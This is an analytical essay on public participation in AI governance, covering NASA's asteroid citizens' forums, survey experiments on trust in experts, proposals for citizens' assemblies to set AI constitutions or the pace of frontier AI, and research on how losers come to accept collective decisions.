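Participants at several tables praised NASA's expertise, and one table wrote "NASA is trusted" before recommending an American-led partnership with international funding. At another table in Phoenix, two people were reluctant to rely on foreign governments, but the group eventually designed a non-profit international agency with expert staff and a board drawn from many countries. One member still preferred NASA alone. The others repeatedly said that an asteroid threatens everyone, which is a reason for other countries to share in the decision even if NASA knows more than they do.

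The briefing may have contributed, since NASA's card mentioned its tight budget while private industry's mentioned savings for government. The question was also about who should lead, which mixes running an operation with authorising it, as RAND's question about AI did. It didn't test perceived legitimacy.

Some of those involved later remembered stronger support for NASA than the ballots show. Sue Hakala, who took part in Phoenix, told Issues in Science and Technology that every table had wanted NASA to do the job and not a private company, which might ask the world, "how much is it worth to you?" Participants may have said this aloud. Mahmud Farooque, who coordinated ECAST, recalled a shift towards a "NASA-led international consortium". But the card for the consortium described a United Nations group in which NASA would have "some seat at the table", which is very different from putting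 NASA in charge.

### What NASA did with the advice

In the third session, participants advised NASA on a choice between two missions. Option A would capture a whole asteroid about ten metres wide in an inflatable bag. Option B would use robotic arms to pick a boulder off a much larger asteroid. Either would bring the rock into orbit around the moon for astronauts to study, and NASA expected each to cost less than $1.25 billion. Overall, 76% chose the boulder option (91% in Boston and 62% in Phoenix). Many of them thought that option would be more useful for defending the Earth or for reaching Mars.

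NASA also chose the boulder. Jason Kessler, who ran the NASA programme that commissioned the forums, told Issues in Science and Technology that the votes weren't among the criteria for the final decision, though the agency's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, thought that public support was not the deciding factor but may have tipped the balance. Johnson had expected people to prefer the boulder, which he considered the most logical choice. The forums' influence is hard to judge because most participants preferred the option that NASA chose.

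The briefing had described the boulder option as better for planetary defence, which participants had just spent the whole morning on. One participant complained that "NASA wants us to select Option B." The agreement between the public and experts is therefore less impressive than it looks.

The tables also varied in how well they used technical advice. Participants at one table asked whether the bag would be a waste if it caught only a pile of rubble, learned from the experts that astronauts could still study it, and chose the bag. At another, a participant called rubble "useless" after the experts' answer had appeared on the screen, and nobody objected. One confident error can decide the recommendation of a table of seven, whereas a few such mistakes in a national vote can cancel out if they favour different options.

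NASA staff had wanted to discuss how to capture an asteroid, not whether to. ECAST's early, broader questions about the mission alarmed some of them. Two tables at the Phoenix forum reached no agreement because members thought exploration should be left to private industry, an option the ballot did not include.

The asteroid programme ended in 2017, and NASA held no more forums of this kind. Kessler's explanation is that a forum needs someone inside the agency with a budget, support from its leaders and a willingness to take the risk. Farooque says other federal science agencies have paid for larger forums but have not used them to inform decisions about their programmes.

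### Which part of the work people give to experts

Participants in the asteroid forums were divided over whether experts alone should decide complex scientific and technical matters. Their average answer was 3.98 on a scale from 1 (absolutely agree) to 7 (absolutely disagree). They had volunteered for a citizens' forum, so the wider public may well be more willing to leave such matters to experts.

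Public support for giving experts a role in policymaking depends on which part of the work they would do. In 2017, a conjoint experiment asked 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania to choose between two policymaking processes, which varied in who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who carried it out. People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. Having experts carry it out instead of a parliamentary committee also added 9 points. Having experts make the final decision instead of parliament made no difference, while a referendum added about 5 points.

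Respondents were keener on experts when the issue was climate change, where experts added 18 points at the design stage, 18 when carrying out the policy and 7.5 for the final decision. People do not seem to hand over decisions just because a subject is technical, since the experiment also treated counter-terrorism as technical, and experts had no clear advantage there in making the final decision. Climate scientists' reputation may matter more than the difficulty of their subject, and it is hard to guess whether people would see AI testers in the same way.

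Governments often divide the work like this. Vittori et al. (2024) give the example of an Italian minister who appointed experts in 2018 to draw up a national AI strategy.

The phrase "independent experts" also describes experts favourably. In a 2025 survey experiment with 2,546 people in Finland, involving university researchers often made a decision seem more legitimate, but involving a think tank made it seem no more legitimate than if the government had acted alone. An AI company's own safety researchers may be the most knowledgeable people available but lack the independence that makes experts appealing.

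Vittori et al. (2023) come closer to measuring legitimacy, because they looked at policies that people disliked. Respondents supported a policy more when a technocratic minister (an expert rather than a career politician) proposed it, especially if it conflicted with their own ideology. Having an expert propose the policy made no difference to support when people already agreed with it.

This could still reflect trust rather than legitimacy. Suppose a left-wing voter becomes more willing to support a spending cut because an economist proposes it. The voter may think the economist has a right to decide, or may conclude the cut must be more sensible than it looked. To distinguish legitimacy from trust, researchers would have to look only at voters who remained convinced that the cut was a mistake.

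Bertsou and Pastorella (2016), in *Attitudes in established democracies show there is still a place*, found that distrust of representative institutions drives support for decisions by independent experts. Such distrust could partly explain why Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted experts to make decisions about AI more than any level of government. If so, an expert regulator might lose support once it had made a few unpopular decisions and people began to see it as another part of the government.

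### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, sets out the argument that AI is too complex for lay people to govern. On this view, evidence rather than voting settles scientific questions. Science has to give more weight to those who know more, whereas democracy gives everyone an equal voice. Most people also hear about AI through exaggerated accounts, whether terrifying or rosy, and the technology changes faster than citizens can deliberate. By the same reasoning, epidemiologists' expertise had to take precedence over public opinion about lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

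The pandemic is a poor example for the argument. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but they had no special knowledge of how many weeks of lost schooling were worth accepting to prevent one death. They also generally advised governments rather than giving the orders.

Ter-Minassian replies that many decisions about AI depend on effects anyone can understand, such as those on privacy and jobs, and that people can learn enough of the technical background. The main evidence is France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot worked with experts over seven sessions and produced 149 proposals. The convention shows that ordinary people can do a great deal of work on a hard subject, but not that their proposals were technically sound. Some members felt that the experts were steering them.

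That reply is about AI policy in general. Ter-Minassian recommends combining experts and the public but doesn't specify who would do what when a company wants to release a model. The Fable 5 case suggests one sensible division, in which experts would measure what the model can do and someone else would decide how much risk to accept, since an engineer has no special authority on that. When NASA was planning its asteroid programme, Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its asteroid initiative* similarly asked whether taxpayers should have a say because of the programme's importance and cost, rather than because of anything they knew about asteroids.

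The NASA participants objected more to danger that came from hurrying than to deaths during the exploration of Mars. On a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable), they rated such deaths 2.9 on average, but gave 4.3 to launching a crew without fully qualified life support to get there sooner. A regulator might want to know whether people feel the same about an AI company that shortens its safety tests to beat a competitor.

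The division is less clear in practice, because measuring involves value judgements too. Testers choose which dangers to look for and when to stop looking. Deciding that Fable 5's testers had done enough, for instance, was partly a decision about how much doubt to tolerate. An expert who reports only that a model is "safe" has accepted the remaining risk on everyone's behalf. It would be better to report what the model did, how often, and how confident the testers are, and let whoever has the authority to accept the risk decide whether the model is safe.

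Citizens would also have to understand those figures. The NASA participants learned a lot in a day, as people did in Stanford's AI forums, but some still misread a simple probability. Organisers could have an expert check participants' written reasons for factual errors before the final vote. The expert would need to correct the errors without arguing about the conclusion, which is easier for someone who doesn't work for the company seeking approval.

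### Where the asteroid comparison fails

Many participants already trusted NASA, a public agency with no commercial rival. Its experts had an interest in public support for their programme, but they weren't selling a product. With a frontier model, many of the people who understand it best work for the company that will profit from its release, and rival companies may profit from a delay. Participants in Phoenix could read an answer on the screen, but in the Fable 5 dispute they would have read two conflicting answers without being able to see all the evidence.

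An asteroid is also a natural threat that nobody wants. In most scenarios, fewer than 7% of participants voted to do nothing, so the argument was mostly about methods. The risk from an AI model, by contrast, comes from a company building and releasing a product that many people want. Keeping the model off the market is a serious option, but those who would have used it would lose its benefits. People who agree about how dangerous a model is could therefore still disagree about releasing it, because they have different things to gain or lose.

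Finally, the organisers could tell participants that the chance of impact was 10%. Astronomers can improve such an estimate by tracking the asteroid, and engineers can test a defence, as NASA did in September 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that someone will use a new AI model for a serious attack, because it depends on what people decide to do with the model. If the asteroid participants had heard one expert put the chance of impact at 1% and another at 30%, they would have had to decide which expert to believe before they could decide what to do.

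## Proposals to let a citizens' assembly decide

Between June and September 2026, three essays proposed giving citizens chosen by lot some authority over AI, not just an advisory role. Kevin Frazier would let a council of Americans decide which principles a model must follow before the federal government buys it. Hélène Landemore would have a large part of humanity help write a constitution for AI. In a third essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed that a global assembly set the pace of frontier AI. The proposals with broader scope generally have weaker means of enforcement.

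### A council for federal contracts

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 people, chosen at random to represent the country, who would serve for two years. They would spend three months learning about AI and the constitutions that companies use to train their models, and then choose three constitutions. AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit candidate constitutions, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions.

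The members would select constitutions rather than draft them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the candidates and test how models trained on each one behave. If advances in AI's abilities made a constitution inadequate, the center could recall the council and suggest amendments. Otherwise the choice would stand for two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace it.

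Because a company could adopt whichever of the three constitutions it liked, the most permissive would probably become the standard in practice. The council could avoid this by choosing three equally strict ones, but only if its members anticipated the problem.

Companies would not be legally required to comply. Frazier expects few to give up lucrative government business, and thinks large firms and non-profits would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. That is plausible for a company that sells a lot to the government. But the proposal allows a company to sell one model to the government and another to everyone else, so the council would control what officials use, and would influence what the public uses only if other buyers followed the government's example.

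The assembly would also have had nothing to decide in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic and the Commerce Department were arguing about what an attacker could do with the model, while a constitution mostly governs what a model tries to do.

### A constitution in three stages

Landemore has wanted a global assembly on AI for some time. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in Fortune that new government agencies might help, but that the world should also plan for something more ambitious and democratic. By August 2026, Landemore doubted there was time to start with in-person meetings. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes starting with the chatbots people already use.

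AI companies would ask their users what, if anything, the technology should do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each had roughly a billion users, so the companies could ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, and would show where regions disagreed instead of averaging their views. People would then discuss and revise the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. The results would go to a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

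The order is sensible if time is short, because each stage produces something usable. But the later stages might never happen, because the assemblies need public money and official backing, and a government that dislikes the project can stall them by doing nothing. Companies can run the chatbot consultation by themselves, so the "global" constitution could end up being written by AI models from the views of chatbot users alone.

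Landemore concedes that such a draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. That correction took generations of campaigning, so it is a poor precedent for a plan justified entirely by the possibility of having only a few years to act.

The models would also shape what they summarise. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of the positions raised and dropped, though a few companies would still control all the models.

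Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the will of a large group is not a fact that a good enough instrument could discover. Different fair methods can produce different summaries of the same answers, so a summary should help people choose a direction without fixing the route. They warn against using AI summaries to make binding decisions or to justify decisions that officials have already made. Landemore's draft would not be binding, so it formally respects the warning. A practical test would be to publish the answers and have several independent groups produce their own drafts. If the drafts disagreed about what AI should never do, no government could honestly cite one of them as what humanity wants.

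In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

### Two races and a stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and promised independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

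Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because the race among American companies is part of a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules, so ending the international race would also remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

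They compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Everyone would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the rest. The stag here is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a country or company gets by racing on.

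Some invented numbers show what follows. The table gives the value to one government of each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 50% will race, and one that puts it at 80% will slow down, even though both want the same things. Convincing the first government that the rival is keeping its word would be enough to make it slow down, without coercion.

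A slowdown is harder to achieve when it depends on more companies. If it needs five other companies to hold back, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all five do is 59%.

Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom every side trusts. The promised evaluators could do some of the verification, but the companies would hire them and define the risk thresholds. That would give a rival company little reason to feel reassured, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

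Their argument works only if the race is a stag hunt. Suppose a government thinks the danger is exaggerated and values the shared slowdown at 2.5 instead of 4. It then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The race is now a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can solve it, because the government would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

There is some evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt. Two chief executives told the UN Security Council in September that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), though this is easy to say. The evidence for governments is weaker. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and that the White House adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down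 by themselves. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. China's complaint is compatible with a stag hunt because it expresses distrust, but Trump's dismissal is much less so. An assembly would have to change his mind, or a successor's, about the danger before its reports on China could matter.

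It is also unclear why ordinary citizens would make good witnesses. They could not inspect a data centre, so they would depend on evaluators. The September promises also covered only Anthropic and OpenAI, not the Chinese companies that Washington worries about. Citizens could more usefully choose the evaluators and set the thresholds, which would address the complaint that companies currently do both.

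### Between advice and binding authority

A company that calls its consultation "democratic" may be offering the public anything from a chance to make suggestions to a veto. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases with a scale modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The scale runs from 0 to 5 according to how much power an authority, such as a company or a ministry, has handed over. The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people, but the table applies the levels to the release of a model.

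| Level | What the citizens do | Applied to a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Inform the decision | The company consults an assembly when it wants to, then decides |
| 2 | Specify the decision | The assembly's answer takes effect unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Make a binding decision | The company cannot veto the answer |
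| 4 | Make binding decisions that start automatically | Every model above a set threshold goes to an assembly |
| 5 | Govern the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide which releases need an assembly and how it works |

The forums by Meta and the assembly in Lausanne were at level 1. Power can differ between subjects within a single organisation. For example, Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might put releases at level 2 and the rules for training its models at level 4. A level therefore means little without the subject it applies to. The next table includes a rough judgement of the level for each of the three proposals.

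| | Frazier's council | Landemore's three stages | Landemore and Tang's assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 Americans, for two years | Chatbot users, then online participants, then assemblies in many countries and a global one | People who reflect humanity's diversity, independent of companies and governments |
| Mandate | Choose three constitutions for AI models | Write a constitution for AI | Set the pace of frontier AI |
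| Power | Decides what federal contracts require | States principles that others can cite | Acts as a witness whom all rivals can believe |
| Enforcement | Loss of contracts | Loss of reputation, research partners and chip deals | Assurance that rivals are also slowing down |
| Level | 3, with some of 4 | 1, or 2 if governments commit themselves | 1 or 3, depending on what rivals promise |

Frazier's council reaches level 3 because the government would have to apply its choice, and partly reaches level 4 because a new council would sit every two years whether or not officials wanted one. But the council would have this power only over purchasing, and the proposal leaves companies at level 0 on releases.

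Landemore's constitution is at level 1 as long as governments may ignore it. Landemore also asks governments to promise action on the results. If they promised to adopt the text or give reasons for not doing so under an agreed procedure, it would be at level 2. The global assembly is the hardest to place. If rivals promised beforehand to keep to the pace it set, it would be at level 3 until one of them withdrew. If they only listened to its verdict, it would be at level 1, despite its large audience.

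Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level can be dangerous if it binds an authority to a badly made decision, and they list what a process needs first. The participants must be representative and informed, for example, and the process must withstand attempts to manipulate it. The authority must be able to bind itself, and the public must know about the process and accept it. The scale also assumes a single authority, which suits a company's training rules better than it suits a release. In June 2026 an assembly with level 3 power over Anthropic could have approved Fable 5, but the Commerce Department could still have switched it off the same evening.

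### Emergencies

Recruiting and holding an assembly like the one in Lausanne takes weeks, whereas Commerce suspended Fable within three days of its release. If a model were helping criminals attack hospitals, few people would want to wait weeks for a decision.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay from 2025, replies that a panel can reconvene very quickly once it exists. Its plan has separate citizens' juries for safety, the economy, rights and global resources, and a further jury to settle conflicts between them. A standing jury would save the time spent on recruitment, but its members would still need time to understand a new incident. If they had to vote the same day, they would probably do whatever the official briefing them recommended.

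A better reply is to change what assemblies are asked to do. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that people tend to lump together as governing AI. Assemblies are well suited to the first, saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They are badly suited to the second, diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. The third, choosing an emergency response, falls in between, so Xiyue would have an assembly set limits beforehand and let officials act within them. An assembly would also do the fourth, reviewing afterwards whether the officials kept to those limits.

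Under this proposal, an assembly might have decided in the spring, before the Fable case, that officials may suspend a model without notice only if it gives attackers substantially more help than existing models do, and that they must tell the company what the danger is within two days. On 12 June officials would have compared the Amazon researchers' report with that rule. If weaker models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic maintained, a suspension would have broken the rule. If officials had evidence of something worse, they could have acted at once. In July an assembly would have reviewed what officials knew and what they told the company, and officials would have found it hard to defend a letter without specifics.

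The thresholds in the House FRONTIER Act, such as 50 deaths, are judgements of the same kind. Congress could ask an assembly whether 50 is the right number without asking it to estimate how many people a model might kill.

Even with limits fixed beforehand, somebody has to interpret "substantially more help" when the decision is made, and a new model may be dangerous in a way that no rule covers. Much would therefore depend on the review. It would be more effective if its findings had a consequence, such as ending the suspension or compensating the company, and if new members carried it out, since those who wrote the limits would be tempted to defend them.

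This division also answers the complaint that democratic bodies are too slow for AI. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei suggested in a February interview that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are slow. Slowness is a good reason to keep an assembly out of emergency decisions, but a weaker reason to exclude it from decisions about a document whose principles Anthropic presumably hopes will last for years.

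### Secret evidence

The US government's tests of what models can do in cyberattacks are classified, and attackers can learn something even from an unclassified report on a dangerous model. An assembly would not need this information to set general limits, but it might need all of it to review a suspension. If the members see only a summary, the officials under review choose what it includes. Showing them everything would require a hundred people chosen by lot to keep the information secret for life.

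A small group drawn from the assembly could perhaps get security clearance and check the summary against the originals. The group would not be quite a random sample, since some people would refuse the background check and others would fail it. But its members would only have to tell the rest of the assembly whether the summary was honest, a much narrower job than deciding the case. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* instead proposes an open ledger of every hearing. That would help outsiders trust the juries, but a jury on safety could not make all its hearings public.

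Secrecy may make some of a global assembly's work impossible. The United States would not describe its best hacking methods to a body that included Chinese citizens, and China would not describe its own to one that included Americans. A witness both sides believed would have to rely on evidence that both were willing to share, such as how much computing power a company is using. A government that was cheating would try to keep the cheating out of that evidence.

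### Who chooses the question

Obsolete makes the most basic objection to nearly every consultation so far, that companies ask people how to adjust AI but never whether to build it. Anthropic helped to gather principles from a thousand Americans but remained free to ignore them, so the exercise amounted to market research. The essay adds that nobody voted for the companies' project and that nobody would. The first claim is fair, but the second goes beyond the evidence, since most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory safeguards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI.

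Frazier's council is open to this objection. Its members would have to select three constitutions, and a member who thought no existing constitution good enough could not refuse to choose. Experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials, so companies that hoped to have their own constitutions chosen could help teach the people choosing. Allowing public submissions helps, but campaigners who can collect 100,000 signatures are also an organised group.

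An administration could also influence the council through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would vet the materials, assess the candidates and decide when to call the council back. Former officials have already described White House involvement in the center's work. An administration that disliked a constitution would not need to overrule the council if it could get the center's testers to describe that constitution as risky.

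Landemore's first questions are more open, because the phrase "if anything" lets people answer that they want nothing from AI. But the companies would ask the questions, and in the American polls small changes in wording changed the answers a lot. A global consultation should let people outside the companies write the questions and test several versions.

Sortition, the selection of citizens by lot, prevents a company from choosing the members, but it doesn't prevent anyone from lobbying them afterwards. It therefore offers only partial protection against capture, which its supporters often cite as an advantage. Two years is a long time for 100 people without a party, staff or a political career to resist an industry worth trillions of dollars. A company six votes short of a majority would need to persuade only six of them. Shorter terms would leave less time for lobbying, but they would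 also leave less time for learning and make members more dependent on whoever briefs them. Rules on gifts, meetings and later employment would probably help more than changing the term length.

An assembly could also choose its own agenda, as a level 5 system would allow. The purpose is to let citizens ask for things even if the organisers find them awkward.

### Enforcing a decision

Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners would cite it, though no court would enforce it. Those who violated it would lose standing and might also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on computing power and chips.

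These penalties would hurt some countries much more than others. European governments depend on foreign chips and computing power, so exclusion would hurt them badly. The United States decides who may buy the most advanced chips, so a coalition could hardly threaten to withhold them from it. Landemore includes it among the countries that would not want to take the risk, but in September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The comparison with the Declaration also weakens the case for urgency, because the Declaration gained its influence over decades, as Landemore says, and many of its signatories still violate it daily.

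Stricter enforcement is easy to imagine within one country. Scripps News describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and require federal approval before a company releases any advanced model. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the federal charters they would need to operate. The bill is far stricter than the three discussed earlier, but it shows that a legislature can write a permit system with real penalties. A legislature could also require the officials who issue permits to apply limits set by an assembly. The state would then enforce those limits, so the assembly would not need the power to punish anyone itself.

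A citizens' assembly would also be easier to defend in a democracy than an unelected body that can cut a country off from chips, because legislators would have granted the assembly its authority and could take it away.

### Local assemblies and global ones

Taiwan has tried a smaller version. Tang says that the government holds an assembly for each category of AI risk, which includes people harmed by that kind of system, and that these assemblies draw up the "social licence" for such systems to enter Taiwan. If officials treat the licence as a condition of entry, the assemblies come closer to authorising deployment than anything in Lausanne or Brussels. Tang oversaw some of them as minister, so an outside account of whether an assembly has ever kept a product out would be stronger evidence than Tang's own description.

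Members of a local forum speak the same language, know the hospitals and schools they are discussing, and advise a government that can pass a law. Forums in different places can also reach different answers, which suits questions such as whether a school should use a chatbot. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises researchers for concentrating on short-lived groups of randomly chosen people. It argues that they should study enduring publics, the larger groups whose opinions shape politics year after year. A weekend forum's recommendations can be forgotten once its members go home, whereas a trade union or a patients' association can keep objecting.

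But a licence to enter the Taiwanese market protects people in Taiwan only from products sold there. Someone in another country could still use a frontier model to attack a Taiwanese bank, even if a Taiwanese assembly had rejected the model. Decisions about extreme risks therefore need either a global forum or an assembly in the country where the company is based. If that country is the United States, a few hundred Americans would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else.

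If a global assembly's membership matched the world's population, 100 members would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. This is fair by ordinary standards, but it would be very difficult to persuade the American government to accept it. Americans might also doubt whether the Chinese members could disagree with their government and go home safely. The assembly could serve as a witness only if both the American and Chinese governments believed it, and making it more representative of humanity may make the American government less likely to do so.

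Many campaigners want both kinds. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly that organisers were then building, with climate as its first subject. The assembly now supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect community assemblies with global deliberation. According to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign's report proposes building public participation into the international system, with local groups contributing their experience and then pressing for reform at home. This would better inform diplomats, but it would be level 1 unless they had promised to act on what they heard.

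### Would the losers accept it?

Even a well-run assembly will leave out nearly everyone its ruling affects. Some of them will lose a product they use or a business they were building, and others will have to live with a model they wanted banned. Political scientists call these people's willingness to accept the result "losers' consent". It is the most demanding form of perceived legitimacy, because winners may approve only because they like the outcome.

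In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested one way of increasing it. They recruited 181 people through Prolific and showed them decisions on workplace policies, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to do both of two activities, only the first, only the second, or neither. The first was a conversation of about 45 minutes with an AI interviewer about their lives and views. The second was exploring a chart that placed each interviewed person according to how strongly an AI model expected them to support the proposal. The chart led participants to three people with different views. They could listen to recordings of each one describing the experiences behind their opinion, and they had to guess how that person would vote.

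People who used the chart rated the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood other people better. They also saw those who disagreed with them as more rational and more deserving of respect. They did not consistently become more curious about those people or more willing to engage with them, and seeing the full range of views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

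Liking the outcome can't explain these results, since everyone had lost. This improves on the polls, most of which never asked people to imagine losing anything. But because the design included no winners, it can't show how much the outcome matters compared with the process. Suppose losers who heard no recordings would rate a decision 4 out of 10, losers who heard them 5, and winners 8. The recordings would have closed only a quarter of the gap between losing and winning. A large gap would mean that an assembly's popularity depended mostly on whether it gave people what they wanted, and that it could lose its authority after two or three unwelcome rulings.

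The sample is also small. If the researchers split it evenly, about 90 people used the chart and 90 did not, so the difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. A study of this size can detect a moderate effect but can't measure it precisely.

No citizens' assembly took part in the experiment, so applying its results to one takes some guesswork. The participants most like people outside an assembly are those who used the chart without having given an interview. They had no say in the material but could hear who had spoken and why. If the effect holds for that group, an assembly could win more acceptance by publishing recordings of its members, including those in the minority, explaining their votes. A programmer who lost access to Fable might accept the suspension more readily after hearing another programmer describe voting for it. Most assemblies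 publish written recommendations, which don't present individual members whom outsiders could recognise.

An assembly's main advantage over a ministry may be that people can recognise themselves in its members. Someone outside the assembly might reason that people like them studied the question and that they would probably have reached the same conclusion. The experiment gives this some support, because participants came to respect individuals after hearing about their lives. But respecting an opponent is different from accepting that person as a stand-in. In a global assembly with 4 Americans among its 100 members, most Americans would not find anyone like themselves.

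Fulay and colleagues did not compare advisory decisions with binding ones, and either could plausibly win more consent. A binding ruling might do so by showing that the assembly had real influence, since many participants in Global Dialogues doubted that giving their view would change anything. On the other hand, people cannot vote out assembly members chosen by lot as they can politicians, so they may accept advice from them more readily than orders. The European experiment on experts is suggestive here, because participants slightly preferred a final decision by referendum to one by parliament. An assembly that proposed limits for voters or legislators to ratify might keep the advantages of both, though it would take more time.

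Researchers who compare an assembly with a minister should report separately the ratings from people who dislike the ruling. If half the public likes an assembly's ruling and rates it 9, while the other half rates it 3, the average is 6. That is higher than the average for a minister's ruling that everyone rates 5. But the people who dislike the ruling accept it more readily from the minister, and they are the ones who would go to court, ignore the ruling or campaign to abolish the body that made it.

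A company could also misuse the chart by making an unpopular decision by itself, then playing its customers moving recordings to reduce their objections. Revel and Pénigaud warned against using such tools to justify decisions already made. A follow-up experiment could show participants the same recordings alongside a decision that plainly ignored them. If approval rose just as much, the chart would be making people more willing to accept decisions without giving them any more say.
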